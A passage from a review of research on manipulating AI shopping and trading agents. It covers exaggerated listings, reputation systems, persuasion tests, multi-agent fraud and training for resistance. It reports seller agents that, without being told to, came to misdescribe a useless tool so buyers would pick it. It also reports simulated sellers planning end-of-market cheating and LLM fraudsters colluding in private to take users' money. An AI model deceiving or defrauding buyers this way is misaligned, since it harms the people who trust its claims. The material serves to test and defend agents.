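The results may differ because some tasks gave the agent less to decide by. A customer in Microsoft's market has specific requirements that the agent can ask sellers about, and a seller's popularity doesn't show whether it meets them. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, no song was the right answer, and the agents read the lyrics of only four of the 48 songs. Cherep and colleagues' matched pairs also left the agent little to decide by. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models revise their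 choices when their own confidence is low and their peers seem highly confident, which fits this explanation.

The source of the claim probably matters too. In Microsoft's market, a restaurant praised itself in capital letters, while the song counts came from the system and recorded real choices by earlier agents. Nobody has varied the task and the source separately with the same models. Until then, a tester should try invented popularity both on requests with checkable requirements and on vague ones such as "a good office lamp". Owners can reduce the risk by adding checkable requirements to vague requests before the agent starts shopping.

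### Sellers that exaggerate without orders

In all these tests, researchers planned the slant. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, studied what happens when vendors simply let agents write their listings. They took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from Apify, an online store. Each buyer needed one fact about one product or account, such as a product's bestseller rank. Combining 30 products or accounts with 12 kinds of fact gave 360 questions for each site.

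Before the market opened, Tang and colleagues ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions, and four answered none. A buyer that picked a tool at random would succeed 28% of the time.

Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a real sample of the tool's output, all the current listings and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its instructions contained one objective, to be selected more often in the next round, and nothing about honesty or exaggeration. The seller could rewrite the tool's description, in up to 300 characters, before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the descriptions, in random order.

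| Model writing the listings | Buyers' success, Amazon | Buyers' success, Instagram | Choices won by the best Amazon tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' own text) | 87–89% | 74–80% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 78–92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93% | 89–92% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 90–93% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 75% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31% | 40% | 11% |

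Under every model, the sellers came to promise more kinds of data than the vendors did, including some that their tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this growth in claims toolflation. The average number of these false promises rose from 0.4 in the vendors' Amazon descriptions to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models. Buyers under those four models did about as well as before, and often did better because a list of specific data helped them tell the good tools apart. The best tool still lost business under three of the four, but to other tools that could do the job.

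Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average rose to 5.6. The sellers also copied the most popular listings, until the descriptions of six tools in one round opened with the same sentence. The buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions, so 61% to 79% of the time they chose the first tool in a randomly ordered list, which was close to picking at random.

One of the ten Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that couldn't answer any of the questions. While its agent described it accurately, no buyer chose it. In the fourth round the agent began presenting it as a product tool, and buyers went on to choose it up to 53 times a round. The agent twice returned to an accurate description, and sales stopped each time until it copied the product tools' descriptions again. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, so it wasn't following a long-term plan, but it could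 see in each round which listings were selling. Under the other four models, the same tool ended with an accurate description and no sales.

The vendors wanted only to sell more, and nobody had told the seller agents to deceive buyers. Each seller agent's prompt included a sample of its tool's output, yet with Gemini, about half of the final claims named data that wasn't in the sample. The buyers lost as much as they would have to deliberate fraud. An owner who lists only likely attackers would leave out these vendors.

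Tang and colleagues prevented most of the damage by adding one sentence to the Gemini sellers' instructions, telling them to describe only what their tools return. Buyers' success on Amazon was 94% with that sentence and 41% over the same rounds without it. Telling the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered buyers' success to 30%. However, the vendor writes these instructions, and the buyer never sees them.

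The market was harsher than a real one in some ways. Buyers saw no ratings, vendor names or usage figures, and they couldn't try a second tool if the first one failed. All ten sellers used the same model, so the experiment can't show how a few exaggerating sellers would affect a market where the rest were honest.

An owner can adapt the method cheaply, since all 600 tool runs cost Tang and colleagues less than $9. The owner runs each tool on questions with known answers, then replaces every tool's description with a near copy of the best tool's description. An agent that still succeeds must be using other evidence, such as its own record of which tools have worked. Tang and colleagues recommend that marketplaces publish such records beside the descriptions, because a marketplace can observe what each tool returns.

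### Ratings and warranties

Ratings are the usual protection against sellers who exaggerate. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested this protection in a simulated market where GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. Sellers chose whether to make a good or a poor product and how to advertise it. Buyers learned its quality only after paying, then left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that other buyers saw after a delay.

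The sellers found the weaknesses of this system without prompting. When Lei and colleagues questioned them about their plans, all of them showed an intention to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them, and an average of 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity after ruining their reputation. Human sellers behave similarly. On eBay, negative feedback rises by 44% before a seller leaves.

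Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warranty backed by a deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a warranted product. If the product was worse than advertised, the buyer received the seller's $8 deposit.

| What the seller does | Profit per sale |
|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good, with no successful challenge | $6 |
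| Sells a poor product as good and loses the deposit | −$2 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share $c$ of the false warranties, a dishonest seller earns on average

$$6 - 8c$$

dollars per sale. This falls below the $4 from an honest sale of a good product once $c$ exceeds one quarter. Challenging also pays for the buyer, who loses $4 on a fake but ends up $3 ahead after collecting the deposit and paying the fee.

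With warranties, the average number of fakes sold per run fell from 46 to 14, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Fakes fell from about 13% of purchases to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by roughly a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. These are averages of only five runs with a 2024 model.

Warranties worked less well in a price war. When Lei and colleagues sent the sellers messages about aggressive price-cutting, the market with warranties had 8 fakes and the market without them had 10, a difference well within the variation between runs. The sellers could also talk to each other in these runs, and fakes were much rarer than in the main experiment even without warranties, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

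The simulation also assumed that anyone who paid $1 would learn the truth. That is realistic for a data tool that is supposed to return a bestseller rank and returns nothing, but less realistic for a dog toy advertised as durable. A real marketplace would have to deal with buyers who make false claims to collect deposits.

An owner whose agent shops in such a marketplace should test whether it uses the warranties. The tester offers the agent equally priced products with and without a warranty, delivers fakes for some of the warranted purchases, and counts how many the agent challenges. If most buyers challenged fewer than one fake in four, cheating would remain profitable at these prices. The tester should also deliver some good products, because an agent that challenges everything wastes $1 on each honest sale.

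## Testing the agent in conversation with a persuasive one

In a conversation, a seller's agent can answer a buying agent's objections. If the buying agent says a laptop is too expensive, the seller's agent can bring up the warranty, and if the buying agent asks for proof of the warranty, the seller's agent can offer a discount instead. The false headlines and slanted listings in the earlier tests mostly did not change in response to the agent. To test a conversation, the tester needs a second model to play the persuader and has to decide how long it may talk, what it may claim and whether the position it argues for is correct.

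### Before and after

In most experiments, the tester records the target's answer to a question, has another model argue for a different answer, then asks the question again. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had the target rate its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then made one argument in the short version of the test and up to four in the long one, replying to the target each time. The claims included 961 matters of opinion, such as whether to allow the sale of lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions.

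They scored a rise in agreement as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{5 - \text{before}}$$

A fall is divided by the largest possible fall instead. A target that moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, while one that moves from 4 to 5 scores 1. This scoring suits a study of opinions, but a buying agent at 4 would probably have bought anyway, so its owner should care more about the move from 2 to 4.

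Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive of the models tested in both versions. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims than Llama 3.3 70B. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o resisted a single argument better than most models, but it gave in more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when the persuader made four arguments. A tester who sent only one message would have wrongly expected GPT-4o to resist better than GPT-4o-mini in a longer conversation.

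As in the earlier tests, some answers would change even without persuasion. When Bozdag and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same claims five more times, its usual score matched its starting score in the experiment only 66% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the match was 16%. Models also change their answers when they reconsider alone. On a set of hard exam questions in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B got 66.7% right after reconsidering alone and 60.7% after debating with copies of itself. A test therefore needs a control in which the agent reconsiders for the same number of turns with nobody arguing.

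The final question also has to repeat the original claim. In some of Bozdag and colleagues' conversations, a strong target convinced a weak persuader to change its position, then reported growing agreement with that new position. When the final question reminded the target of the original false claim, its agreement dropped. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* makes the related point that a model may say it agrees with whoever it is talking to but answer differently in a neutral setting.

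### Persuaders that are sometimes right

To avoid rewarding an agent that never changes its mind, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, had the persuader argue for a plausible wrong answer if the target's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. After each of three messages, the researchers asked the target the question again but kept this out of the conversation history, so that the target would not notice it was being tested.

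These are the results after three messages on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as law, health and science:

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% |

GPT-4o's accuracy under misleading persuasion was 27%, which sounds worse than 51% because it also counts the questions GPT-4o had wrong from the start.

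The gap between the two columns shows how well a model distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. It is 34 points for GPT-4o and 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted almost any correction. Even GPT-4o's gap is hard to interpret, because a model probably gives up wrong answers more easily than right ones. On a second set of questions, about safety, GPT-4o abandoned only 12% of its right answers but corrected only 26% of its wrong ones.

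Gemma-2-9B gave up 86% of its right answers in this test, but only 18% in Qu and colleagues' test, where six peers disagreed with it. The two tests used different questions, and the peers stated their answers once, while the persuader here argued its case three times. An owner needs at least one test of each kind to know whether a model is stubborn.

GPT-4o-mini had written most of the persuader's messages in advance, so those messages did not adapt to the target's replies. Weak models may be persuaded without such adaptation. Just repeating the wrong answer changed 76% of the open models' right answers across both sets of questions, slightly more than citing evidence did. Among right answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repetition changed 32% and citing evidence changed 41%.

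Extra length can also make a message more persuasive. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that showing the target the persuader's reasoning raised the persuader's success by 21 percentage points on average, but that meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could work just as well. It also found that reasoning models were harder to talk into wrong answers, by up to 10 points. A tester can add a second persuader that sends irrelevant text as long as the first one's arguments. If both succeed equally often, the agent isn't weighing the arguments.

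All these experiments measured answers to questions. A model lost nothing by abandoning a correct belief about contract law, and it couldn't look the fact up. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether persuasion affects an agent's later work on web research and coding. It found no reliable link between how easily an agent changed its stated view and how much its behaviour changed, though it used only one persuasive statement and five tasks of each kind. An owner therefore can't use any of the percentages above to estimate what share of an agent's payments another agent could influence.

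### One persuader in a group

Some systems have several agents discuss a decision before anyone acts on it. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, had three agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, with a majority vote after the third round. One of the three was told to argue for a wrong answer and never give it up. That agent cut the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%.

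Not all of that is persuasion, because the saboteur also has a vote. Suppose each honest agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Three of them would reach a correct majority 78% of the time. If a saboteur replaces one, both of the others have to be right, which happens only 49% of the time. Accuracy has fallen by 29 points before anyone has said a word. (With agents that make the same mistakes, the fall would be smaller.)

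The change in accuracy between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion, because the saboteur votes in both. Across four sets of questions, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points with GPT-3.5 and by 12 to 25 with Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 9, and the other agents agreed with the saboteur less as the debate went on. Each set had only 100 questions, and Amayuelas and colleagues ran each set five times.

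Extending the debate to nine rounds didn't help the groups recover. One reason may be that the saboteur never gave way. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study manipulation in networks of agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent repeatedly mixes its starting opinion with the current opinions of the others:

$$x_{\text{new}} = s\,x_{\text{start}} + (1-s)\,\bar{x}_{\text{others}}$$

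Here $s$ is the agent's attachment to its starting opinion. Suppose two honest agents start at 0 (don't buy) with $s = 0.3$, and a persuader stays fixed at 1 (buy). The honest agents are at 0.35 after one round, 0.47 after two and 0.52 after three, and they settle at 0.54. If they buy above 0.5, a test that stopped after two rounds would miss that the persuader gets them to buy. A persuader that started at 1 but also had $s = 0.3$ would bring them only to 0.26, so a test should instruct its persuader never to concede.

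Discussion also makes agreement less informative. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of three models but made groups more likely to choose a wrong answer unanimously. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 if they had reconsidered separately. A trading team with one very persuasive researcher could have the same weakness. Its owner would then learn more from the members' opinions before the discussion than from their consensus afterward.

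The persuasive agent may itself be misinformed. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024), Ju, Wang and colleagues trained one agent to back its statements with persuasive evidence, then edited its internal parameters to replace a fact with a falsehood. They did not instruct it to deceive anyone. In a group chat with ordinary agents, it invented plausible evidence for the falsehood and convinced more of them as the conversation went on. Some agents stored the chat and consulted it later, so the falsehood could keep spreading after the edited agent had left. The agents were small open models of the time, and the attacker needed full control of one of them. A misinformed agent can also do damage without such tampering. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), giving one of three agents a false passage lowered the group's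 accuracy by 4 to 6 points on one set of questions, while giving one agent a true passage raised it by 3 to 5.

### Fraud over forty rounds

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied simulated payments rather than answers. They filled a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all played by language models. The fraudsters posted bait, such as fake investments or prizes, then switched to private messages, built trust and asked for money. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, played the users in most runs.

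One success rate is the share of private conversations in which a model got money, and the other is the share of all users it defrauded. Claude Sonnet 4 got money in 77% of its private conversations but defrauded only 17 of the 100 users. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60% of its conversations but defrauded 41 users, because it posted and commented far more and its accounts promoted each other's posts. The conversation rate is more relevant to an owner whose agent already talks to strangers.

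Success rose steeply with the length of the conversation:

| Rounds | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| 20 | 37.3% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 45.9% |
| 40 | 60.2% | 76.5% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that long conversations weaken a model's ability to recognise fraud. The table doesn't establish this, because more rounds also give the fraudster more attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing between rounds 20 and 30. But the table does show that tests of three or four messages are too short. In Bozdag and colleagues' experiment, most of the persuasion happened in the first two arguments, but that persuader argued for its claim from the start, whereas a fraudster may spend many rounds on small talk before mentioning money.

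The victim's model mattered as well. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, the fraud succeeded in 46% of conversations with Qwen-2.5-32B, 10% with the larger Qwen-2.5-72B and none with DeepSeek-V3 itself. The simulated users also played people with random ages and personalities, some presumably trusting, so an agent instructed to protect its owner's money might resist better even on the same model.

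Fraudsters did much better when they could confer in private. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41 users with a private channel and 17 without one, when it succeeded in 35% of conversations. With the channel, 41% of the users its accounts contacted heard from at least two of them, which resembles fake consensus delivered through direct messages. A tester can imitate this by having an accomplice pose as a satisfied customer and contact the agent halfway through a negotiation.

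Ren and colleagues tested several defences. Warning labels in private chats did not protect users from DeepSeek-V3, whose success rate went from 46% to 50%. The number of defrauded users fell from 15 to 3 when a monitoring agent banned suspicious accounts, and to 2 when users warned each other. Small differences in these counts mean little, because the number of users DeepSeek-V3 defrauded without any defence varied from 11 to 15 between experiments.

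### Bargaining over real goods

That benchmark used imaginary money, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents had $100 each to spend on the belongings of employees in the company's San Francisco office. Over a week in December 2025, they struck 186 deals for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* puts the total at just over $4,000, or about $22 a deal.

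AI Insight Log's *Anthropic's AI-Powered Marketplace* reports that agents running on Anthropic's Opus model got about $4 more per item than agents running on the smaller Haiku, and that people with the weaker agent often didn't notice. If that second-hand figure is right, the difference was nearly a fifth of the average price. A better bargainer can get a better price without misleading anyone, so this isn't evidence of manipulation. But a persuader that slightly raises every price could take more from an owner over a year than one obvious fraud, and the owner would have less reason to investigate.

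The participants were colleagues who had little reason to cheat each other. The reporters who talked a vending-machine agent into giving away its stock were trying to exploit it, so their conversations with it are still better evidence of what a hostile negotiator can do.

### Why results with people don't carry over

Studies of models persuading people show how capable the persuader can be. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders with a financial incentive tried to influence people taking an online quiz for a reward. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for the right answer, which raised people's scores, and when it argued for the wrong one, which lowered them, though its persuasiveness differed between the two cases. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports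 that access to personal details about an opponent made GPT-4 more persuasive than human debaters, with 81% higher odds of increased agreement. If a human debater would have succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would have succeeded about 64% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 56% to 72%.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes that persuasiveness depends on the setting even among people, and that conversation may work better than a single message.

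These figures don't predict how often an agent will give in. Meaningless padding did not sway people in these studies, but it did sway some models in studies of models. An attacker can also rehearse against a copy of the target's model until something works, then use the same words on every agent that runs on that model. And a person agreeing more with a political claim is a different outcome from an agent making a payment. The persuader's ability to argue fluently for either side does carry over, so a tester can use an ordinary model as the persuader.

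### A test with good deals and bad ones

A buying agent can be right to give in to a good argument, so the test has to include sellers who are telling the truth. Suppose the agent is shopping for a refurbished laptop. Its owner wants at least 16 GB of memory and will pay up to $400. The listing gives a price of $380 and doesn't mention the memory. The laptop has 16 GB in half the cases and 8 GB in the other half, and the agent can check by looking up the serial number on a mock manufacturer's page. The seller's agent has instructions to close the sale and always claims the laptop has 16 GB.

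The tester records what the agent would do from the listing alone, then lets the conversation run, sometimes for up to 40 rounds. The tester judges the result by whether the agent sends the payment, not by what it says about the laptop. The test uses the three controls described above: the agent reconsiders alone, the seller only repeats its claim, or the seller sends filler text.

The price can also be negotiable. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), the buyer has a private budget, the seller has a private cost, and each is told to refuse any deal beyond its own limit. A deal within the limit can still be a poor one, so the tester needs a baseline. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses simple programs that concede a fixed share of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. One that concedes 10% and starts at $300 with a limit of $400 would offer $310, then $319, then about $327. If the agent regularly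 pays the same seller more than this program does, its negotiating is costing the owner money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing nine models' results in 2,160 supply-chain negotiations with the outcome that theory predicts for rational bargainers.

Suppose the 16 GB laptop is worth $450 to the owner and the 8 GB one $250. At $380, a good deal gains $70 and a bad one loses $130. If a share $q$ of the deals on offer are bad, and the agent accepts a share $a$ of the good ones and $b$ of the bad ones, its average result per offer is

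$$70a(1-q) - 130bq$$

Here are four invented agents:

| Agent | Good deals accepted | Bad deals accepted | Result if half are bad | Result if one in ten is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | $14.25 | $30.85 |
| Trusting | 85% | 51% | −$3.40 | $46.92 |
| Looks up the serial number | 95% | 2% | $31.95 | $59.59 |

The trusting agent's rates are only illustrative and come from how often GPT-4o corrected wrong quiz answers and abandoned right ones. This agent would do more harm than good in a market where half the sellers lie, but it does better than the cautious agent where few sellers lie. The agent that checks does best in both markets.

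The share of bad deals will rise over time, because dishonest sellers return to an agent that pays them. If each conversation has a 5% chance of deceiving the cautious agent, a seller who opens 20 conversations under new names has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, even if he learns nothing from his failures. The tester should let the same seller try again under new identities and report how many attempts he needed to get the first bad payment.

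## Training the agent to resist

Training should teach the agent to act on a claim in proportion to the evidence for it, because an agent that ignores all news can't trade on any of it.

### How sure the agent has to be

How much evidence is enough depends on what the trade can win or lose. Say a trade gains 3% if a report is true and loses 6% if it is false. If the report has a probability $p$ of being true, the average result in percent is

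$$3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is more than two thirds. In general, a trade that gains $G$ or loses $L$ is worth making when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The same report can therefore justify one trade and not another. If the gain were 6% and the loss 3%, a one-third chance that the report is true would be enough to break even.

The earlier takeover rumour started at odds of 1 to 100, and each independent source doubled those odds. A two-thirds chance means odds of 2 to 1, so the agent should buy after eight independent reports but not after seven. It should not buy after seeing one report copied eight hundred times.

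Training only on false claims can't teach this. The table shows the average result per claim for three agents, depending on how many of the claims they meet are true:

| Agent | All false | Half true | Nine in ten true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Believes everything | −6% | −1.5% | 2.1% |
| Buys on 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones | −0.6% | 1.05% | 2.37% |

If every claim in training is false, training will teach the agent to believe nothing, because that gets the best score. Adding true claims fixes this, but the proportion of true claims also matters. An agent that couldn't tell true claims from false ones would learn to buy on every claim if more than two thirds of its training claims were true, and on none if fewer were. It would have learned how common lies were in its training data, which may be very different from how common they are on its news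 feed.

### Good and bad persuasion together

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, made training data from arguments between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, about trivia questions. At each turn they generated several alternative replies, some under instructions to give way and some under instructions to resist, and continued the conversation from each. They scored every reply by the correct answers in it and in everything that followed from it:

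$$s(\text{reply}) = \text{correct}(\text{reply}) + \sum s(\text{next replies})$$

When two alternative replies to the same message gave different answers, the researchers made the higher-scoring one the preferred reply in a training pair. An agent scored well for accepting a good argument when it was wrong or rejecting a bad one when it was right. The researchers discarded surplus examples of resistance to balance them with examples of acceptance.

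They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the other one. The functions $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ give their probabilities before training and now, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The quantity falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other.

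The results for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B show why the balance matters:

| Training | Kept a right answer against a wrong argument | Gave up a wrong answer for a right one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Only accepting | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Only resisting | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

On this test, training only to resist didn't make the model better at resisting. It did help on a separate test in which an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds. The model adopted the false claim 15% of the time, down from 61%, though balanced training also cut the rate to 23%. In some runs, the model trained only to resist began refusing to answer questions. Before the researchers asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 73% for the untrained model. Its accuracy barely changed after the question, falling to 43.5%, so a tester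 who measured only steadiness would have rated it excellent.

The balanced model seems to decide by comparing how plausible the two answers are given its stored knowledge. In the 8B version, the probabilities it assigned to the two answers were enough to predict correctly, in 96% of cases, whether it would switch. This is a good method for trivia, but stored knowledge doesn't include whether police arrested someone last night, so the skill may not carry over to news.

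Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way on the persuasive conversations they had used for testing, with separate questions for training and testing. The results differed sharply between their two subjects:

| Training | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
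| None | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| An instruction to be cautious | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Only resisting | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but the model still abandoned three quarters of its right answers on subjects such as law and science. A small model can perhaps learn a general rule for recognising the safe option, but it needs the relevant facts to recognise the right legal one. Judging news also depends more on knowing the facts than on a general rule.

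### Teaching a threshold

Balanced training still has to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare pressure and accept testimony, using labels that ignored this difference. They varied the weight on acceptance. With no weight on it, the model never accepted a reliable source and rejected 85% of worthless ones. With the highest weight, it accepted 97% of reliable sources and rejected none of the worthless ones. At a middle setting it accepted 54% and rejected 30%, both worse than the untrained model's 67% and 52%.

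They then told the model how reliable each source was. In their puzzles, the model first chose between two answers, and a source then asserted the other one. The model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. A model that is 70% sure has odds of 7 to 3 in its favour. If a source that is right 75% of the time contradicts it, those odds are divided by three, giving 7 to 9, so it should switch. For a model that is 80% sure, the same contradiction reduces the odds from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, so it should keep its answer.

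Preference training on examples labelled by this rule raised the model's rate of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. Stating the rule in the prompt, without training, raised it to 72%. When the model was instead trained to imitate correct answers, the rate was only 50%, so the comparison between a better and a worse reply seems to have been necessary. The preference-trained model was a little too cautious, typically relying on a source only if it was about 10 percentage points more reliable than the rule requires.

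This is the closest published work to the acting threshold for a trade, and it is easy to adapt. Suppose an agent initially gives a rumour a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A report from a source that is right 90% of the time raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, so the agent should make the trade that risks 6% to gain 3%. A source that is right 80% of the time raises the chance only to 50%, so the agent shouldn't make the trade. Training examples can vary both the starting chance and the source's reliability, so that no single reliability figure is always enough to justify buying.

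The method taught the model to trust the reliability figure a source claims for itself, which a manipulator could exploit. When an independent audit gave a different figure, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. For a trading agent, software should supply the reliability figure in a field that outsiders can't write to, and the training examples should include sources that lie about their record. Yang and Yeung also think the training data would have to include conflicts between audits and sources' claims, but they haven't tested this.

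### The same decision with and without a crowd

Consistency training targets social pressure more directly. The trainer asks the model a question and records its answer, then adds an irrelevant cue such as "I think the answer is B" to the question and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. Nobody has to write correct answers, because the model's own answers serve as the training targets.

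*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied consistency training to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training made the model less likely to agree with users' wrong suggestions without lowering its general knowledge scores. Training it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, cut their success rate on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. A trading agent with the same problem might reject real breaking news because it resembles a fake.

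The method also assumes that the model's answer without the cue is good. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the method can make a model that already flatters its users flatter them more.

The tests by Irpan and colleagues used only misleading suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, added correct ones. They trained two small models with four versions of consistency training, which match the model's words, its internal activity, its attention or the frequency of its answers. Under all four, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, because the easiest way to be consistent is to ignore the suggestion. The suggestion was right in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but in 144 of those the recorded answer from Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models, disagreed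 with it, so the training target was wrong.

The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the version that matched internal activity removed 82% of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions when they came before the answer options, but only 17% when suggestions of similar strength came after them. Placing training suggestions in several positions made the protection depend less on position, but didn't teach the models to recognise correct suggestions.

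This trade-off may be partly built into the models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models that deferred most to users also updated most on other new information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that yielding to unsupported pressure and revising an answer for good reasons rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Adjusting these neurons and heads could make some models slightly more selective, but the two behaviours remained hard to separate.

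### Making the crowd uninformative

Reinforcement learning can reward correct decisions directly. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on two-choice questions that included claims such as "90% of people choose X". The claimed majority was right exactly half the time. The model received a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus if the majority was wrong. It lost points for following a wrong majority or contradicting a right one, and got no bonus for agreeing with a right one.

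On new subjects, the model's accuracy rose from 70% to 83% when the crowd was wrong and from 84% to 92% when it was right. When trained only on wrong crowds, however, the model kept its original choice more often against a wrong crowd (84% of the time, up from 64%) but less often when the crowd was right (71%, down from 90%). It had apparently learned to oppose the crowd, which a manipulator could exploit by having fifty accounts recommend the opposite of what he wants.

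Wang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training on written examples of independent reasoning. In 50 sampled answers, the model trained on those examples used phrases about thinking for itself 89% of the time but applied relevant knowledge only 12% of the time. Owners should therefore judge a trained agent by its trades, because it may have learned only to imitate a careful trader's wording.

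Resistance to false majorities carried over well to irrelevant distractions, less to claims of expert support, and hardly at all to changes in the order of the options. The model could also work out the answers for itself, so it lost nothing by ignoring the majority. A trading agent often can't work out the answer alone, and it needs to learn from others when they have independent information.

In a better training set for trading, the correct action would depend on the number of independent sources, not the number of posts. For example, the correct action would be the same for one post as for ten copies of it, but different for ten posts with ten separate sources. Job titles should also not affect the correct action unless software has verified them. When Qu and colleagues gave one of six disagreeing peers a title such as "team leader", models abandoned right answers 20.6% of the time, up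 from 15.6%, and corrected wrong ones slightly less often. Nobody seems to have tested this training design on a trading agent.

### Opponents that learn

A fixed collection of fakes goes out of date when manipulators change their methods. In 2020 Thomas Spooner and Rahul Savani addressed a similar problem by training a market maker against an adversary that also learned. The adversary chose the market conditions and gained whatever the market maker lost. The market maker became more cautious without an explicit penalty for risk, and it outperformed conventionally trained market makers even when the adversary was absent. But the simulated market consisted only of prices and orders, so the adversary could make conditions difficult and could not lie.

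Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hide-and-Shill*, moved the contest to social media posts about crypto tokens. One program writes promotional posts, others reply to or amplify them, and a detector tries to flag the manipulative comments. Leaving out a charge for the amount of information it processes, the detector's reward for each correctly classified comment is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{|P_{\text{later}} - P_{\text{now}}|}{P_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

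where $P$ is the token's price. A correct decision before a 50% price change earns about 20 times as much as one before a 2% change, so the detector learns most from posts that accompany large movements.

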